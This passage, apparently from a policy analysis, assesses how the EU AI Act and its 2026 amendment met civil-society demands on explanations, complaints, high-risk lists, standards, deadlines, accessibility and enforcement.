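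A refused benefit easily meets these conditions. The welfare office would have to tell the claimant, for example, that the system scored her application as likely to be ineligible and that an official relied on the score. With that information, she could argue on appeal that the system used the wrong income figure. The signatories wanted explanations for decisions involving any AI system covered by the Act, in a form accessible to people with disabilities, but Article 86 covers only high-risk systems and doesn't mention disability.

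The traveller's position is less certain. If border guards refuse her entry because of the system's output, she can ask for an explanation. If they only take her aside for more questions, they can argue that the effect on her wasn't significant enough. EU or national law may also restrict the right, so governments could limit it for border control. A visa applicant who is still abroad may have no right to an explanation, because the Act applies to affected persons "located in the Union".

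Neither of them can rely on Article 86 yet. It has formally applied since August 2026, but the August 2030 deadline for public authorities' older systems also applies here.

All these rights also depend on the system counting as high-risk. If the provider of the welfare system declares that it isn't high-risk, the claimant loses her right to an explanation unless a regulator disagrees.

### Complaints and other remedies

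Article 85 of the adopted Act allows "any natural or legal person" with grounds to suspect an infringement to complain to the market surveillance authority. This includes associations with legal personality, and the article doesn't require a complainant to have suffered any harm. It contradicts the round-up, in which Amnesty International and its partners wrote that the Act doesn't let public interest organisations complain to national supervisory authorities.

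The EU's own practice supports this reading. The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* is open to individuals and organisations, and Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, lists public interest organisations among the tool's possible users. The tool would rarely help the claimant or the traveller, because it covers only systems that the AI Office supervises directly, such as those built into very large online platforms. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* reports that complaints about other systems go to national authorities. People who use the Commission's tool must also identify themselves. If national authorities adopt the same rule, it could deter someone with insecure immigration status.

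The round-up's other criticisms are better supported. It points out that the Act gives people no right to have an organisation represent them, and it questions whether regulators will be able to enforce the rules. The statement had asked for complaints to trigger an investigation, but Article 85 only requires regulators to take them into account in their work. A regulator must evaluate a system if it has "sufficient reason" to think the system endangers fundamental rights, so a well-documented complaint could lead to an investigation, though the regulator decides whether the evidence is good enough.

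The traveller may have a slight advantage here. For border systems, each member state must appoint as regulator its data protection authority or another body that meets the same legal conditions. That body can check the secret section of the database, which she can't see.

A successful complaint could force the provider to correct the system or withdraw it from the market. But Article 85 gives the regulator no power to overturn the decisions to refuse the claimant her benefit or the traveller entry to the country. They would need to challenge those decisions through an appeal or a court case under other law.

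The signatories wanted the Act itself to provide a basis for going to court, including a right not to be subject to systems that are banned or don't comply, but lawmakers created no such right. Their reason, given in the Act's preamble and on the European Commission's *Recital 170* page, is that EU and national law already provide effective remedies for people harmed by AI. This is a reasonable answer for the claimant, who can appeal against the refusal and use the explanation as evidence, but it is less convincing for people who never learn that a system was involved.

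Lawmakers did make it easier for groups to sue. Article 110, which has applied since 27 July 2026, adds the AI Act to the laws that consumer organisations can enforce through collective actions under a 2020 EU directive. Bank customers whom a credit-scoring system has treated unlawfully could benefit. The claimant and the traveller probably couldn't, because their disputes are with the state and the directive protects consumers in their dealings with businesses.

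### Help from equality bodies

Some public bodies can investigate on people's behalf. Article 77 gives authorities that enforce fundamental rights law, such as equality bodies and data protection authorities, access to the documents the Act requires. If the documents aren't enough to determine whether someone's rights have been infringed, these authorities can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a technical test of the system. An equality body that suspected the welfare system of discriminating against single mothers could use both powers.

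Since the 2026 amendment, national bodies that protect fundamental rights must request documents about an AI system from the market surveillance authority. The authority must obtain them from the provider or deployer if necessary and pass them on without undue delay. EDRi and its partners argue that the extra step will slow investigations and weaken independent oversight, especially of police and migration systems.

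They are right that the route has become less direct, but their paper doesn't mention that the amendment also widened the power. It used to cover only documentation on high-risk systems in Annex III, and now covers any information or documentation created or maintained under the Act that the authority needs for its work. According to the preamble, these authorities also keep any power they have under other laws to demand information directly from companies and public bodies. A data protection authority with strong powers of its own may lose little, while an equality body without them will depend on the regulator's cooperation.

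### Accessibility

The 2021 proposal left accessibility for people with disabilities to voluntary codes of conduct. Under Article 16(l) of the final law, providers of high-risk systems must meet the EU's accessibility requirements. The welfare office's system would therefore have to be accessible to a blind official, for example.

The duty to make high-risk systems accessible falls on providers, although the signatories had complained in 2021 that the draft had no such requirements for providers or users. For systems that are not high-risk, the Act still relies mainly on voluntary codes, which may cover accessibility among other subjects. But the information that Article 50 requires must be accessible whatever the level of risk. For example, a shop's chatbot must tell a blind customer in an accessible way that it is a chatbot. The AI Act doesn't require the rest of the conversation to be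 accessible, though other EU law, such as the European Accessibility Act, may.

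## What became of the demands on risk lists, standards, the environment and enforcement?

The rights of the welfare claimant and the traveller exist only if the system they face counts as high-risk. Many of the statement's remaining demands concern who decides which systems are high-risk and what those systems must do. Of the 13 recommendations in Goals 1, 7, 8 and 9, lawmakers met one, partly met six and rejected six.

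| What the signatories wanted | Final law | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| A way to add bans and transparency duties without new legislation | Regular reviews, but changes need legislation | Not met |
| Written criteria for adding to both lists | None in Article 5 or Article 50 | Not met |
| The same power to change the eight areas of Annex III | A review every four years, but changes need legislation | Not met |
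| A longer Annex III | Some insurance, health and biometric uses added; no migration forecasting | Partly met |
| Public figures on the resource use and emissions of all AI systems | Energy records for general-purpose models, available to regulators | Partly met |
| Standards limited to technical matters | Standards may cover every requirement for high-risk systems, including those on bias | Not met |
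| Standards based on universal design | No such condition | Not met |
| A guaranteed role for civil society and public bodies in writing standards | A duty to balance interests, but no guaranteed seats | Partly met |
| No effect on national laws about transparency, discrimination and other rights | Room for stricter national laws on workers and facial recognition | Partly met |
| Data protection for people under guardianship | No special rule | Not met |
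| No exemption for the EU's large databases | Compliance by the end of 2030 | Met |
| Properly funded enforcers | A duty to provide adequate resources, without figures | Partly met |
| The same rules for AI that affects people abroad | EU-based deployers covered, exports not | Partly met |

### Who can change the risk lists

Under Article 7, the Commission can add, change or remove high-risk uses in Annex III by delegated act, which takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects. A new use must belong to one of the eight existing areas and be at least as risky as the uses already there. The areas, the bans and the transparency duties in Article 50 can change only through new legislation. Nathalie Smuha (2025), in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, draws the same contrast between the high-risk annexes and the bans.

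Lawmakers offered reviews instead. The European Commission's *Article 112* page reproduces the legal text, which requires a review of the bans and the Annex III uses every year, and of the Annex III areas and the transparency duties every four years, starting by August 2028. But the Commission could already propose a new law, so a duty to consider doing so gives it none of the power the signatories wanted it to have.

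There was a good reason to refuse this power, because the EU treaties let the Commission amend only the "non-essential elements" of a law by delegated act, and a ban on a whole practice is hard to call non-essential. The power could also have worked against the signatories. Unlike the 2021 proposal, the final Article 7 lets the Commission remove uses as well as add them, and a similar power over Article 5 might have let it drop bans.

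The European Commission published its first yearly review, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), on 20 May 2026, almost 22 months after the Act entered into force. The Commission had consulted member states, read 547 responses to a public consultation and sorted 3,791 reported AI incidents. It identified one potential gap in the bans, AI-generated intimate and child abuse material, which negotiators had agreed 13 days earlier to close.

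Because Article 5 contains no criteria for new bans, the Commission had to infer some. It would consider a ban only if a new practice undermined EU values or Charter rights and no other EU law dealt with it adequately. The signatories wanted roughly this kind of test, but it is in a report that the Commission can rewrite, not in the law.

Several respondents asked for a ban on emotion recognition in migration. The European Commission saw no immediate need for one, because it had no empirical evidence that the high-risk duties were failing to protect people. Those duties did not apply yet, so there could be no such evidence. The Commission did mark the subject for further consideration.

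### What joined the high-risk list

The signatories wanted new Annex III areas for healthcare and insurance. Lawmakers created neither, but added some healthcare and insurance uses to the existing area on essential services. EIOPA's *The AI Act and its application in the insurance sector*, a summary from the EU's insurance authority, confirms that Annex III covers risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance. Motor and home insurers can still use AI to price their policies without meeting the high-risk duties, a gap the Commission said it would monitor.

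In health, the list now includes systems that triage emergency patients or help public authorities decide who is eligible for healthcare. It also covers more biometric systems than the 2021 proposal did, including emotion recognition, but leaves out systems that only verify that people are who they claim to be.

Amnesty International and its partners criticised lawmakers in the round-up for not adding migration-forecasting systems to the high-risk list. A forecast doesn't decide any one person's case, which may explain the omission, but it can influence where a government sends its border guards. Since migration is already one of the list's eight areas, the Commission could add this use without new legislation if it judged the risk high enough.

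However, the Commission may have to wait to use its power under Article 7. The *Article 7* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives 2 December 2027 as the date from which the article applies to Annex III systems, because the 2026 amendment postponed the whole section containing it. The Commission could argue that it can act sooner, since Article 97 grants the power for five years from August 2024.

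The round-up also criticises the list for omitting fingerprint scanners and other biometric identification at close range. This seems too sweeping, because the migration area covers systems for "detecting, recognising or identifying" people, except those that verify travel documents, and doesn't require identification at a distance.

### How a provider can opt out

The exception that lets a provider declare its own Annex III system not high-risk is newer than the statement, so it doesn't affect the grades. The European Commission's *Article 6* page sets out the rule, which works as follows:

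1. The provider decides whether its system poses no significant risk because it does one of four limited jobs. It may perform a narrow procedural task, improve work that a person has already finished, detect departures from earlier decisions without replacing human judgment, or prepare for an assessment.
2. The provider checks whether the system profiles people, meaning that it uses personal data to evaluate such things as their finances, health or behaviour. If it does, the system is always high-risk.
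3. If the exception applies, the provider documents its reasoning before it sells the system or puts it into service.
4. The provider registers itself and the system in the EU database. It doesn't need anyone's approval.

Software that sorts benefit claims by type might qualify as a narrow procedural task. A system that scores each claimant's likely eligibility profiles claimants by evaluating their finances, so its provider could not lawfully use the exception. The round-up calls risk classification "a self-regulatory exercise", which overlooks the profiling rule and the regulators' power to overrule a provider and fine it for evading the duties, although regulators must first notice the misclassification.

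The Commission was supposed to publish guidelines with practical examples by 2 February 2026. They were still a draft that summer, open for comment until 23 July, according to its page *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*.

The Commission's proposal for the 2026 amendment would have abolished the duty to register these systems. Lawmakers kept the duty, but the entry no longer has to include a summary of why the provider considers the system not to be high-risk or a list of the member states where it is available. EDRi and its partners object that this makes self-exemptions harder to scrutinise. The provider must still state which of the four conditions it relies on, but a researcher in Lithuania, for example, can no longer tell from the database whether a system is available there.

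In the preamble to the amendment, the European Union justifies the shorter entry as simpler and more proportionate. This saves providers little work, since they must still write the full assessment and only avoid summarising it. For police, migration and border systems, the entry goes into the secure section of the database and also omits the condition.

### Who writes the standards

The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to look for biases in their data that could lead to discrimination, and to take appropriate measures against them. It sets no limit on how much error rates may differ, for example between men and women. Amnesty International and the other signatories wanted legislators to settle such questions and standards bodies to deal only with technical matters.

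Article 40 does not make that distinction. The Commission asks European standards bodies to write standards for all the requirements on high-risk systems. If it accepts a standard and publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal, regulators must presume that a system following the standard meets the requirements it covers. Providers may comply in other ways, but they must then show that their method is good enough, so most will probably prefer the standard.

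Engineers are better placed than lawmakers to write test procedures for each kind of AI system, but Article 40 also lets standards bodies influence how much unequal treatment is acceptable, which is not only an engineering question. The Commission can write its own "common specifications" if a standard neglects fundamental rights, but it would do so by an implementing act rather than through Parliament.

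The statement describes the standards bodies as "opaque private bodies largely dominated by industry actors", though it gives no membership figures. National standards organisations vote on European standards, while groups such as ANEC can join the discussions but not vote. Article 40 requires participants to ensure a balanced representation of interests and the effective participation of all relevant stakeholders. It doesn't reserve a place for anyone, including the equality bodies and data protection authorities the signatories wanted involved.

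Article 40 also does not require standards to follow universal design, the principle that products should work for as many people as possible, including people with disabilities. Providers of high-risk systems must obey EU accessibility law even if the standard they follow does not provide for accessibility.

The signatories also feared that common EU rules would override stronger national laws. According to the preamble, the Act prevents member states from restricting the development, marketing or use of AI unless it expressly allows them to. It allows stricter laws on facial recognition and, under Article 2(11), laws that give workers better protection. It has no comparable clause for national laws on access to information or discrimination, although existing EU law on these subjects still applies.

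### Late standards and the new dates

The signatories had warned that the law relied too heavily on standards bodies. In 2026, lawmakers postponed the high-risk duties. In the preamble to the amendment, they cited "the delayed preparation of standards" and delays in setting up national authorities as reasons, and concluded that compliance had become more burdensome than expected.

| Systems | Original date | New date |
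|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses, such as recruitment and welfare | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and toys | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The Commission had proposed that the duties for Annex III systems apply six months after it confirmed that standards and other support were available, and no later than 2 December 2027. Lawmakers set a fixed date instead, so the duties will start then whether the standards are finished early or are late again.

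EDRi and its partners argue that the EU should have solved the problem by issuing timely guidance and giving authorities more resources, not by changing the law. They also point out that companies have to prepare for the duties anyway. The official case for the change is stronger for small providers, which would have had to interpret broad legal requirements without a standard to follow. But the EU caused some of the delay itself, since the Commission missed its deadline for the classification guidelines. People affected by high-risk systems did not cause these delays, yet they will wait 16 months longer for most of their protection.

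### Systems already on the market

The duties may never apply to many systems. Under Article 111(2), a high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. According to the preamble to the 2026 amendment, a provider that has sold a single unit before that date can keep selling the same model without additional obligations, as long as the design stays unchanged. Public authorities are the exception and have a separate deadline of August 2030.

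A company could therefore sell one copy of a recruitment system in November 2027 and still be selling it in 2035 without meeting the high-risk requirements. EDRi and its partners warn that this encourages providers to rush products to market before the deadline. Software usually changes often, so many systems will eventually come under the rules, but providers now have a reason to keep their changes small. The bans apply to old systems too.

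### Machinery

Before the 2026 amendment, the Act's requirements were due to apply directly to AI used as a safety component in machinery, if the machine needed a safety assessment by an outside body. The amendment moves machinery to the part of Annex I where most of the Act does not apply directly. The Commission must instead write matching requirements into the EU's machinery rules, which must apply by 2 August 2028. The official aim is to spare manufacturers two overlapping sets of rules while keeping a consistent level of protection.

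EDRi and its partners attribute the change to pressure from industry and the German government. They argue that machinery law deals with physical safety and is a poor tool against bias, opacity or the surveillance of workers. Their concern about surveillance is less convincing than the rest, because Annex III lists, under employment, systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance, whether or not they are part of a machine. The new machinery rules must also reflect the Act's requirements on data and human oversight, but the Commission does not have to copy the duties of the companies that use the machines.

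The overlap argument may apply beyond machinery. By August 2027, the Commission must specify where it will limit the Act's requirements for other regulated products because existing product law already gives equivalent protection. Under the amendment, the Commission may not reduce the overall level of protection, so the effect will depend on how strictly it judges equivalence.

### Energy and emissions

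The 2021 proposal required no figures on the energy use or emissions of AI systems. The final law requires providers of general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, to record their models' known or estimated energy consumption. They must show the record to the AI Office or a national authority on request, but do not have to publish it. Most providers of open-source models are exempt.

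The round-up calls this "a tentative first step" and says the Act's reporting standards will provide basic transparency. That is generous, because the public gets no right to see the figures. The Act also requires standards on the energy and other resources that high-risk systems consume, but sets no limits on that consumption. By August 2028 the Commission must report on progress with standards for developing general-purpose models efficiently, and consider whether binding measures are necessary.

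### EU databases and national authorities

The 2021 proposal exempted AI in the EU's large migration and security databases if it was in use before a cut-off date, unless later changes to the databases' legal basis significantly altered the AI. These databases include Eurodac, which holds asylum seekers' fingerprints, and the Schengen Information System, which police and border guards use to search for people and objects. Lawmakers replaced the exemption with a deadline. AI systems that are part of these databases before 2 August 2027 must comply by 31 December 2030 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2024).

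This recommendation counts as met because a later start date does not lower a grade. The round-up objects that the delay leaves plenty of time to normalise surveillance. The criticism is fair, especially as these systems affect people who are often in a weak position to challenge a decision.

The signatories had pointed out that the Commission expected each member state to need only one to 25 full-time staff to enforce the Act. The final law requires governments to give their authorities adequate money, equipment and permanent staff, including experts on fundamental rights, but sets no minimum. Governments must report on these resources every two years. In May 2026 member states were still designating authorities, though the deadline was August 2025. Under the 2026 amendment, the AI Office is also to receive adequate resources, subject to the EU's normal budget procedure.

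### People under guardianship and people abroad

EU data protection law allows the use of sensitive data in an emergency when a person is physically or legally unable to consent. The signatories feared that this rule might not protect people whose guardians make decisions for them, and wanted the Act to protect them. Lawmakers left data protection law unchanged and added no rule for this group. Since the 2026 amendment, more companies and authorities may process sensitive data, including health data, to detect and correct bias. This could reveal discrimination against people with disabilities, but more organisations may also handle their data without consent.

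The statement's last demand was that EU-based providers and users follow the same rules when their systems affect people outside the EU. Article 2 meets part of this demand, because the Act applies to deployers established in the EU. A company in Paris that uses AI there to rank job applicants in Morocco must therefore meet a deployer's duties. The 2021 proposal already covered users located in the EU, so the signatories gained little on this point.

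The Act applies to providers only if they supply systems in the EU. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows that lawmakers did not change that wording in 2026. The limit follows the logic of product-safety law. The Act therefore bars a European company from selling an employer in Madrid a system for reading workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, but does not stop it from selling the same system to an employer in Rabat.
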